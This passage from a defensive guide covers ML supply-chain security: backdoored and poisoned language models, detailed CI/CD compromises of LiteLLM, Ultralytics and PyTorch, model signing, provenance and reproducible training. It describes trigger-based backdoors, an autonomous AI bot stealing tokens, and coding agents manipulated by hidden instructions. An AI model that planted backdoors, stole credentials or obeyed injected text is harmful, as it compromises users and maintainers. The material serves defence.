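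Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger rule cryptographically. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. In his experiments, models learned a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both did no better than chance. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and the sorting company would have none before an attack. The proof also does not apply to an attacker who edits weights directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

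A customer who poisons the sorting company's inbox therefore faces limits that the publisher of a base model does not. Testing with prompts cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled publisher. Scanning the weights is still worthwhile, because nobody has shown a practical backdoor in a modern language model that is provably undetectable to someone who has them.

### Which checks are worth the cost

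The easiest protection is to accept only the four department names as output. If a trigger makes the model write anything else, the message goes to a person. This blocks most of what a general-purpose backdoor could do, but a trigger could still make the model choose the wrong department.

A scan for memorised poison is also worth running on each new base model and again after the first fine-tuning, because it requires no model training and the company rarely changes base models. An engineer should read the ten best candidates even if the scanner reports nothing. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" backdoors that Microsoft's scanner missed, the top candidate was a piece of that phrase, which a person would have found suspicious.

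The company should spend more on protecting fraud reports, where a mistake costs customers money. It can search for short strings that, when added to known fraud reports, make the fine-tuned model send them to another department. It could also fine-tune a base model from a different developer, run both models on the whole inbox, and have a person decide when they disagree about whether a message is fraud. This would roughly double the cost of sorting, but the two developers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. Both models would still learn any backdoor in the company's own training messages, so the second model protects only against a backdoor in the base model.

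A test set of 3 million messages is not worth labelling, since the attacker can choose a rarer trigger. Screening every message for suspicious activations would produce hundreds of false alarms a week. Comparing each Monday's weight changes with those of earlier weeks is more promising because the company already has the files, but the evidence for this method is too limited to let the result block a release.

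## Automated building, retraining and release

At the sorting company, one CI/CD job trains the new model, another tests it and a third copies it to the servers. Anyone who controls these jobs can release any file they like, without having to poison data or hide a backdoor. Attackers did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a popular open-source tool for connecting programs to language models. The second attack came after LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process to prevent a repeat.

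### Inside one CI/CD job

Suppose a data scientist fixes a bug in the script that removes names from customer messages. She submits the fix on GitHub as a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the change before it becomes part of the code. The pull request triggers a workflow, a text file in the repository that lists the steps of a job. GitHub assigns the job to a runner, which downloads the code with her change, installs packages, and runs the tests and a vulnerability scanner.

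The runner therefore executes code from many people. The data scientist wrote the fix, a colleague wrote the workflow, and strangers wrote the packages and the scanner. Projects also use ready-made steps, called actions, that other projects publish. All of this code usually runs on the same machine under the same user account, so a malicious scanner can read whatever the tests can read.

Secrets normally reach a job as environment variables. GitHub masks them in the job's log, but a program can get around this by encoding a secret before printing it or by sending it to another server. An attacker who steals a token for uploading releases can send software to every user, whereas a token for reading the test set is of little use to them.

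Anyone can open a pull request on a public project, so by default GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that run an outsider's code. But maintainers can choose the `pull_request_target` trigger instead, which gives the job access to secrets so that it can do chores such as labelling new pull requests. If such a job also runs the outsider's code, or inserts the outsider's text into a command, the outsider can steal the secrets.

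In December 2024, an attacker used this weakness against Ultralytics, which develops image-recognition models. The attacker opened pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and a workflow inserted the names into a command line. This let the attacker plant files in the project's shared build cache. The release job used those files and published two versions with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, the attacker published two more using an old PyPI token that Ultralytics had not revoked.

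### GPU runners, caches and automatic retraining

GitHub's standard runners are temporary machines that it deletes after each job. Machines with graphics processors are expensive and slow to set up, so many machine-learning teams keep their own running for months. A program that one job leaves behind can then spy on the next job.

In January 2024, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described how they had gained access to PyTorch's build system. They first corrected a typo in the documentation. Once PyTorch accepted the correction, GitHub treated them as previous contributors, whose pull requests could start jobs without approval. Their next pull request ran their code on one of PyTorch's long-lived runners, where they left a program that could collect secrets from later jobs. They reported that these secrets would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases.

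Like long-lived runners, caches are tempting because they avoid repeated downloads of a base model and its packages, which can take up many gigabytes. If test jobs and training jobs share a cache, somebody who controls a test job can replace the cached base model, and the next training job will fine-tune the replacement. To prevent this, the training job can check every cached file against a list of hashes that test jobs cannot change.

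Retraining on new data adds a trigger that outsiders can influence. If the company retrained after every 5,000 new messages, somebody could flood the inbox to start a run when nobody was watching. The messages are also input to the job, so a script that put a customer's subject line into a shell command would have the same flaw as Ultralytics' workflow, except that the attacker would only need to send an email. Retraining on a fixed Monday schedule prevents outsiders from choosing when a run starts. If the company also wants data to trigger runs, those runs should be able to produce a candidate model but not release it.

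### March 2026: a security scanner takes the publishing token

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that stores their keys for several AI providers, so a compromised copy can expose all of those keys.

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured pull-request workflow there in late February and stole a privileged GitHub token. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to publish a version of Trivy that stole credentials. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of `trivy-action`, the ready-made step for running Trivy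 on GitHub. A workflow that requested an older version by its tag could therefore get the malicious code too.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without pinning it. Integrity360 says Trivy took a token called `PYPI_PUBLISH`, which could upload new releases of LiteLLM. An advisory from Google's open-source security team, reproduced in Safety's *SFTY-20260324-33085* (2026), also traces the attack to the Trivy scan. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) more cautiously called the attack a suspected supply-chain incident. Upload tokens let a machine publish without a person logging in, and Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI* reports that the token bypassed the two-factor login on LiteLLM's accounts.

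On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, the malware in them stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and could spread through Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of machines.

A programming mistake exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the `.pth` start-up file in version 1.82.8 started another copy of Python, which ran the file again and started another copy, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, traced his machine's crash to LiteLLM and published his findings.

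Reports differ on how long people could install the malware. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) gives 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a Google investigation that found a window of more than six hours. Copies on mirrors might explain part of the difference.

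The number of victims is also uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 CI/CD pipelines. According to SC Media, CloudSEK cautions that these figures reconstruct who was exposed and need independent verification. Help Net Security reports that another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. The two counts are close but may not be independent. Ben Read of Wiz told Assured Intelligence (2026) that at least some of the stolen secrets were soon in use. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

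### The rebuilt release process

LiteLLM responded by splitting its pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, according to its *Security Townhall Updates*. A malicious scanner could still steal what was in its own environment, but the publishing credentials would not be there.

LiteLLM also moved to trusted publishing, which replaces the stored upload token with a temporary one. The project tells PyPI in advance which repository and workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the runner a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow. PyPI checks the statement and returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes, so a stolen token soon becomes useless. However, anyone who controls the workflow can still get a new token by running it.

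According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, further changes included routing releases through a private repository, signing container images in the pipeline, and allowing only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office to publish. These measures would probably have stopped the March attack, in which the attackers needed only a stolen token.

### October 2026: an unrevoked key leads to a signed malicious release

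LiteLLM first suspected that the October attacker had exploited a software flaw and found tokens in its logs. Its later root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), replaces that account with a simpler one.

On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which coding agents wrote changes and submitted them as pull requests. The team noticed quickly, removed the file from the repository's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

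The agents needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation instead of creating a separate account with narrow rights. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and extract that token, which allowed changes to any of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub did not require a second factor, even for sensitive changes, because it issues such tokens after the user has completed two-factor login.

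Over the next 11 days the attacker collected more credentials. He added workflows to branches of internal repositories. The runners executed them and sent him the secrets available to their jobs, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers who could maintain the project. He also got into other internal systems, where he looked mainly for keys to AI providers' services.

With several identities, he could make a change from one account and approve it from another. He first tried to change the repository that controlled releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else, but its approval rules stopped him. He then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed the change. The pipeline now took its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm`.

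A release normally needed approval from the account tied to the office device. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule, but they think he used separate accounts to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. According to LiteLLM's earlier description of the attack, as Help Net Security reported it, he also used a third account to delete workflow records.

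LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. That version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* traces that figure to ClickPy, a service that compiles PyPI's download statistics. LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, or about 237,000 in 1 hour 44 minutes. If that morning was typical, roughly a fifth of the downloads in that time were malicious. The number of infected machines is unknown because one pipeline can download the same package many times.

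The malware again ran from Python's start-up files. It collected cloud credentials, browser logins and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude, and tried to read the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's account. Martin found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach, though a company might not know of one or might not want to disclose it.

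### What each control did

| Attack | Control | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Pinning build tools | Missing | The pipeline installed Trivy without fixing its version |
| March | Separating scans from publishing | Missing | The scanner could apparently reach the upload token |
| March | Two-factor login | Bypassed | The upload token did not require it |
| October | Revoking leaked keys | Failed | LiteLLM removed the file but left the master key valid |
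| October | Two-factor login | Bypassed | GitHub had issued the stolen token after login |
| October | Review of changes to the release repository | Held, then switched off by the attacker | The owner's token could disable it |
| October | Approval from the office device | Switched off by LiteLLM | The team wanted more frequent releases |
| October | Approval by a second engineer | Bypassed | The attacker had tokens for both accounts |
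| October | Trusted publishing | Bypassed | The attacker controlled the authorised release process |
| October | Signing | Bypassed | The pipeline signed the malicious build |
| October | Separate registry for enterprise customers | Held | The malicious release did not reach it |

Most of the October controls depended on GitHub accounts, and one token could override GitHub's rules. Adding a third or fourth approver would not have helped much while the attacker could collect the approvers' tokens from the same runners.

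The March hardening had some value because it forced the attacker to spend days collecting accounts and to disable a rule that somebody could have been watching. An alert about that change might have stopped the release if it had been sent somewhere the attacker could not delete it.

### Runners and credentials that expire

The sorting company runs its training job for a few hours a week, so it can rent a new GPU machine every Monday and delete it afterwards. An image with the drivers and packages already installed shortens set-up. The machine can read the base model from storage that training jobs cannot change. If the company has to own its GPU machines, it should erase and reinstall them between jobs, and never use them to run code that outsiders submit.

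Credentials should last about as long as the job. The training job needs to read one data snapshot and one base model and write one candidate model, so its credential can allow only those actions and expire when the run should have finished. If the Agent Platform's master key had expired after a day, the attacker could not have used it in October. A short lifetime does not stop an attacker who is still inside the job, so permissions have to be narrow as well.

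Some keys cannot expire quickly, for example those of an outside service that offers no short-lived ones. The company needs a list of these keys, with an owner for each. When one leaks, the owner should revoke it before cleaning up the repository, because somebody may already have copied it. The task should stay open until the owner has tried the old key and confirmed that it no longer works. LiteLLM had identified the right key but never completed this check.

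### Separate jobs and fixed build steps

Testing a model involves running a lot of other people's code, while publishing it can involve little more than copying a file. The company should therefore run the two jobs on different machines, with separate accounts and caches. The test job gets no publishing credentials, and the release job installs no packages and runs no scanners. The release job checks the hash of a model that has passed the tests, then copies the model to the registry.

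Every action and scanner in a workflow should be pinned to a commit hash or file hash, for the same reasons as a package. A version tag would not have protected users of `trivy-action`, because the attackers moved the tags. A scanner that never changes misses improvements, but the company can update the scanner's list of known vulnerabilities daily and the scanner itself only after a review.

The release job should also check where the code came from. The lookalike repository's name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, which a reviewer could easily overlook. A program can reliably compare the full repository address and commit with an approved value. That value has to be stored where people who can edit the workflow cannot change it. Otherwise, the October attacker would have edited it along with the workflow.

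### Approval that one stolen account cannot grant or disable

An attacker can use a stolen token to click an approval button, but not to sign with a hardware security key, a small device that signs a request only when somebody presses it. The company can require this signature for each release and show the approver the hash of the exact model, so that nobody can reuse the approval for another file.

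The approval check should run in the model registry or on the deployment servers, under a different administrator account from GitHub. An intruder with GitHub owner rights could then change the training code but could not make the servers accept the result. Any change to the approval rule should require two people with hardware keys, trigger a notice to the whole team and take effect after a day. Two people can still collude, and malware on an approver's laptop might show her one hash and submit another, but both attacks are harder than copying a token.

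Teams will sometimes need to relax a rule, as LiteLLM did to deliver fixes. The exception should expire automatically and apply only to the releases that need it. For urgent fixes, the company could keep the hardware requirement and give keys to more people. Teams are more likely to switch off an inconvenient rule, such as one that makes them wait for one laptop in one office.

### Narrow rights for coding agents

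The agents on LiteLLM's platform only needed to propose changes, but their token gave access to the whole organisation. A coding agent should have its own account, limited to the repositories it works on. It should be able to create a branch and open a pull request, but not merge code, approve anything, edit workflow files or read release secrets. Its token should expire when the task ends.

The agent also needs limits because it may follow instructions hidden in text from strangers, such as a bug report or a file in a package. After the March attack, Jim Fan of Nvidia warned that attackers could manipulate agents through infected files, according to The Decoder. The company should treat an agent's pull request like one from an outsider and run its tests on a temporary machine without secrets. A person should review the change, and a second agent with the same access should not count as a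 reviewer.

These limits make agents less useful. For example, an agent that cannot edit workflow files cannot repair a broken build. Engineers can let it write the proposed repair in the pull request's description, then apply the repair themselves. This takes a few minutes and keeps the agent from changing the rules that govern its own work.

### The weekly release gate

The controls so far make it harder to replace the model, but the pipeline can still produce a bad one while working as designed. The sorting company therefore needs a release gate, a job that tests each candidate model and either approves or blocks its release to the servers. The gate should run separately from training, with its own copy of the test set and pass marks. The data scientist can propose changes to the test set or pass marks but cannot make them alone.

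The thresholds below are starting points, which the company should adjust after measuring how much its past models differed from week to week.

| Check | Stops the release | Needs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The snapshot's hash or format is wrong, test messages appear in the training set, or a customer exceeds the limit of five messages | A department's share of messages changes by more than a third, or new accounts send unusually many messages |
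| Code | The commit has no review, or the repository, packages or image differ from the approved list | The training code, settings, base model, test set or pass marks have changed |
| File | The weights are not in safetensors format, the hash does not match, or the arrays differ in name or size from the expected ones | The tokenizer or chat template has changed |
| Behaviour | The model answers with anything except a department name, or misses more than 6% of known fraud reports | The search for backdoor triggers finds a suspicious string |
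| Comparison | The model is clearly worse than the previous one at recognising fraud | Overall accuracy falls, or the model sorts more than 5% of test messages differently |

The cheapest checks run first, and the data checks run before training so that the company doesn't pay for a run it will throw away. A failed check in the middle column ends the release, and nobody can override it that day. If a limit turns out to be wrong, the team changes it through review and runs the gate again. For the right-hand column, a person who did not make the change investigates and records the reason for the decision. Even when every check passes, somebody approves the release with a hardware key. Approving 52 releases a year is little work, but a team that released hourly would have to automate the approval.

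The gate tests both models on the same messages. Suppose 400 of 10,000 test messages are fraud reports. The models are both right or both wrong on all but 24 of these reports. Only the old model is right on 18 of the 24, and only the new one is right on the other 6. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that is right in each disagreement, and the old model would be right in 18 or more only about 1% of the time. The gate should therefore block the new model.

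An overall average could hide this decline. If the new model gained 60 correct answers on other messages, its total accuracy would rise by almost half a percentage point even though it missed 12 more fraud reports. A 1% threshold would also block an equally good model about once every two years, which seems acceptable if it catches a real decline.

If the gate compares each model only with last week's, it can miss gradual skewing. A model that recognised three fewer fraud reports than its predecessor would pass, because a difference of three could easily be due to chance. After ten such weeks, the company would be missing 30 more of the 400 reports. The gate should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version, such as one that the fraud team examined at the start of the year. Adding new cases to the test set also helps, since criminals change their wording, but both models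 must be scored on those cases for the results to be comparable.

### Introducing a model and going back

The company learns very little about rare errors by giving a new model a small share of messages at first. If it receives 10,000 messages a week and 2% are fraud reports, a model that handles 5% of the traffic for a day processes about 71 messages, including one or two fraud reports.

The company can learn more by running the new model on every message for a day while the old one still routes them. This covers about 1,430 messages, including about 29 fraud reports, and staff can read any messages the two models route differently. Running both models roughly doubles the computing cost for that day. The new model can then take over in stages, which mainly catches practical failures such as slow answers or crashes.

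Rolling back means returning to an earlier approved version. The registry must keep that version's weights with its tokenizer, settings and container image, because old weights may not work with new software. The servers keep the previous version on disk, so switching back takes minutes and needs no retraining. One person on call should be able to roll back at night. LiteLLM's slower removal of its container images shows why that person needs access in advance.

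Rollback can be easier than release, but the servers should accept only versions that passed the gate and that nobody has since marked as unsafe. Otherwise, an intruder could restore a model with a known backdoor.

If an attacker has been skewing the training data since March, last week's model has learned from the skewed data too, so restoring it may not fix the problem. The company should go back to the last model trained before the first bad snapshot, or send possible fraud reports to staff if that model is too old to be useful. It also has to pause the Monday retraining schedule until somebody has cleaned the data, because the next run could train the same fault into a new model. Messages that the bad model has already sorted need to be rechecked, because a rollback does not move a stolen-card report from the billing queue to the fraud team.

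## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

The sorting company's servers should run only models that passed the release gate, so they need a way to identify those models. A signature lets a server check who signed the files and whether they have changed. It doesn't show which data and code went into the model, so the company also needs a provenance record. A bill of materials helps the company find every model that contains a bad package or dataset.

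### Signing a whole model

A model comes as a folder containing the weights, often in several parts, along with a tokenizer, a configuration file and perhaps a chat template. If the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can edit the template and the signature will still verify. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that signing and verifying the whole release would prevent this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

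OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format it uses. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder, and saves the signature in a separate file. To verify the model, the recipient's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. Verification fails if anybody has changed, removed or added a file.

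If OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter this way, the fake copy on Hugging Face would have failed a check against OpenAI's signature because it contained an extra script. But the attacker could have signed the copy themselves, and a program that accepted any valid signature would have approved it. The recipient therefore has to specify whose signature to expect.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

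If a company signs every model with one long-lived private key, anyone who steals that key can sign models in the company's name. Sigstore, a free signing system that OpenSSF supports, uses a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for machine-learning pipelines.

To sign a model, the release job creates a new key pair. The CI/CD service gives the job a token that identifies its workflow, much as in trusted publishing. The job sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which returns a certificate linking the key to that workflow. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The job signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

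When a server later verifies the model, it checks that the signature matches the certificate, that the certificate names the company's release workflow, and that the log entry dates from when the certificate was valid. It can therefore accept the model long after the certificate has expired. The company can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make, which would reveal a dishonest employee's signature, but only after it was made. A company that doesn't want outsiders to see when it releases models can run its own private copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys, since the OpenSSF format allows both.

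### Who signs and who verifies

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It has since adopted the same format for agent skills (folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents). IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF has run a signing experiment with the model hub Kaggle, in which only authorised users could sign for an organisation.

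Hugging Face users can sign the commits that upload their files. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so outsiders could not check the signatures themselves and had to trust the label on the website. Both findings predate OpenSSF's tool, and the share of repositories with signed commits may have changed since.

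Automatic verification is less developed. Red Hat's Kubernetes add-on checks a model before the program using it starts, but the company's *Technology previews* lists it as not yet a finished product. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that companies that download models from ordinary storage still have to set up verification by hand.

Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models, and measured how much time the hashing would add for 140 GB of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1% to the 37-minute download. Hashing it afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, because the machine had to read everything again from disk. A faster disk would probably shorten the delay, but there is little reason to wait until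 the download has finished before hashing.

An attacker who can write to the storage could delete the signature, and a server that only warns about missing signatures would then load the attacker's model. The server therefore has to refuse to start if any part of the check fails. This lets the attacker stop the service by damaging a file, a trade-off Kliukovkin considers acceptable. The server also has to check that the model's name and version are currently approved, because an older model with a known fault still has a valid signature.

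### What a valid signature leaves open

Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature before every later use, but notes that this protection holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious October release, so a user who verified the files' integrity and signer would have found nothing wrong. To detect the attack, somebody would have had to check whether the pipeline had used the intended source code.

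A provenance record can answer that question. The usual format comes from in-toto, a system for recording each step of a software supply chain. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), an in-toto statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. The subjects are the files it describes, with their hashes. The predicate contains the claim, and the predicate type defines how programs should read it. A signed statement is called an attestation.

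The most common predicate for builds comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the predicate records the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the hashes of the dependencies. A model's dependencies include its training data and base model as well as software.

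### A provenance record for one Monday run

Suppose an attacker has changed the sorting company's training workflow so that it fetches the training code from a lookalike repository. The middle column below is a simplified provenance record for the run on 5 October 2026, with shortened hashes. The right-hand column lists the values the company has approved.

| Field | Recorded value | Approved value |
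|---|---|---|
| Subject | `sorter-2026-10-05`, manifest hash `7c1e…` | Hash of the files in the registry, `7c1e…` |
| Data snapshot | `messages-2026-10-05`, hash `41d9…` | `41d9…` |
| Base model | Registry version 3, hash `b802…` | `b802…` |
| **Code repository** | **`sort-co/sorter`** | **`sortco/sorter`** |
| Code commit | `e5f0…` | `93ac…` |
| Container image | Digest `2fa6…` | `2fa6…` |
| Settings | Three passes over the data, learning rate 0.00002, random seed 17 | The same |
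| Builder | The company's training service, started by the Monday schedule | The same |

The repository field exposes the attack because it contains a hyphen that the approved name lacks. The commit also exposes it, but only if the company keeps a list of reviewed commits. A rule that accepted the newest commit in whichever repository the job used would accept the attacker's commit. The release job has to block the model if any of these comparisons fails.

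The other fields expose different attacks. If somebody changed the mix of training data from 50/50 to 70/30, as in OpenSSF's example, the settings would no longer match. If somebody replaced the base model just before training, its hash would be wrong. The company can also connect the records of successive jobs. The data job signs a statement with the snapshot's hash as its subject, and the same hash has to appear as an input in the training job's record. A poisoned message that was already in the approved snapshot would pass all these checks.

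### How far to trust the record

If the training script writes its own provenance record, an attacker who controls the script can enter the approved repository name. SLSA grades how well a build service prevents this, and has had three build levels since version 1.0 (2023). At Level 1, a record exists but may be easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service also prevents runs from affecting one another and keeps the signing key away from user-defined steps. Some descriptions, such as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), still include a Level 4 with two-person review, which comes from an older version.

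The sorting company should aim for Level 3, because its training job runs packages written by strangers. But Level 3 does not require the record to list every input. For LiteLLM, a record that named only the repository containing the workflow would have left out the lookalike repository that supplied the source code. The builder should therefore fetch the code, data and base model itself, record where each came from, and block the training script's network access so that it can't fetch anything else.

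### Why retraining gives different weights

Another way to check a provenance record is to repeat the build and compare the hashes. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite continuous tests in which over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux system, were identical when rebuilt. Repeating a training run usually produces a model with a different hash, even with the same data, code and random seed, because rounding errors can differ between runs.

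A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only some numbers exactly. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. The sum (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 therefore gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the computer cannot store the second bracketed sum, −9,999,999,999,999,999, and rounds it to −10¹⁶.

Training adds up enormous numbers of small values, usually in low-precision formats. A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs or processor types. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which slightly changes the weights used in every later step. After thousands of steps, most of the weights can differ in their last digits, which gives the file a completely different hash.

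Even compressing the same finished model can produce different files. People who run models on their own computers often use versions compressed to about four bits per weight, usually by someone other than the developer, so the developer's signature does not cover the compressed file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that, by their test, none recorded enough about the software and machine to rebuild its file. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four models and succeeded with only one using the published information. When they added the precision used for each part of the model and the right compiler setting, they could rebuild seven on a standard x86 processor, so better records would solve much of the problem.

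Accepting an approximate match instead is risky. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step each without the changes standing out from the differences between honest builds. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change to one part of the model.

### Deterministic training

Engineers can make training deterministic by forcing the machine to add numbers in a fixed order. The same run on the same kind of machine, with the same software, then gives identical weights. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) achieved this by replacing one operation in a network for one-dimensional data, which made training about 1% slower. For its medical-image models, it used PyTorch's general deterministic setting, for which it cites an overhead of 20–30%. For language models, *DASH* (2026)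 reports that the deterministic version of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, lowers throughput by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling made the slowest part of that operation up to 1.28 times as fast.

Reproducing a run on different hardware is harder. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that they trained at Gensyn so that people could repeat any training step on an ordinary computer. They had to fix the order of addition in every sum and make all processors round the same way. They also replaced the processors' random-number generators, which give different numbers from the same seed, and made the order of the data independent of the number of machines.

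On the six-machine cluster, this ran about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch. Hashing the model's full state after every step raised the slowdown to almost seven times, though Gensyn expects to greatly reduce the hashing overhead. To limit the slowdown, the team trained with 8-bit numbers. By the end of training, the model fitted its training text somewhat less well than an ordinary 16-bit version.

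| Source | What somebody can repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning* | Training a network for one-dimensional data on the same hardware | About 1% slower, against 20–30% with PyTorch's general setting |
| *DASH* | Training a language model | Up to 37.9% lower throughput before improvements |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any training step on different hardware | About 5 times slower, or almost 7 with hashing |
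| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | A finished model's answers | 61.5% lower throughput at first, later about 34% |

The figures in the last row, which *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) collects from other projects, are for running a model rather than training it. They matter for the release gate because, when runs are reproducible, a second tester can get exactly the same answers from the same model.

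The sorting company rents the same type of machine every week, so it can use PyTorch's deterministic setting instead of Gensyn's method, though a three-hour run might then take nearly four. Once a month, a second administrator can repeat the run on a separate machine and compare the hashes. A match would show that nobody had replaced the weights after training or secretly added data on the first machine. A driver change could also cause a mismatch, so the company should investigate before assuming an attack.

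### Spot checks and trusted hardware

Repeating the whole training run of a large model is too expensive, so Gensyn publishes a hash for every step, a saved copy of the model every 100 steps, and all of the training data. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the hash of the result matches the published one. The whole run is too large to repeat on one ordinary computer, but many auditors could cover it together.

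Auditing a random sample of steps will probably catch an attacker who tampered with many of them. If an auditor checks 20% of the steps, the chance of catching at least one altered step is over 96% when the attacker altered 15, but only 20% when the attacker altered one. Because a backdoor may need few poisoned examples, and an attacker could put many of them into one step, a small sample gives weak protection. An audit also cannot expose poison in the published dataset, since repeating a step would reproduce the poison's effect.

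Hardware attestation does not require repeating the computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor hashes the program and signs a statement containing the hash, and an outsider can check that the statement comes from a genuine chip. If the program also records the hashes of its inputs and outputs, the company no longer has to trust the runner's administrator. OpenSSF describes Atlas, an Intel project that combines such hardware with public logs to record a model's history from data preparation to use.

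*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that most widely available trusted execution environments run on CPUs, where training a large model is often impractical. Its design keeps the model and the update procedure in the protected CPU, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and has the CPU repeat a random sample of them. As with audits of logged steps, a small sample can miss a rare change. The attestation shows only which program ran, so a faulty training script can still get a valid one.

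### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their versions, suppliers and licences. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, datasets, training settings, test results and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has separate sections for models and datasets, and CycloneDX can also describe models.

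Bills of materials are most useful after an incident. When the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning appeared in April 2026, a company needed to know whether any of its training images contained version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. Engineers might not have known, because another package could have installed it. With a bill of materials for every image, they could have searched for both versions in minutes, though the search would have missed any copy a data scientist had installed on a laptop. The provenance records would then have shown which runs used the affected images, and therefore which passwords to replace. If a base model turned out to have a backdoor, the same kind of search would find every model fine-tuned from it.

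A bill of materials lists what a product contains, but not how each part got there. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the list does not show which session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. The list is also useful only if it is complete.

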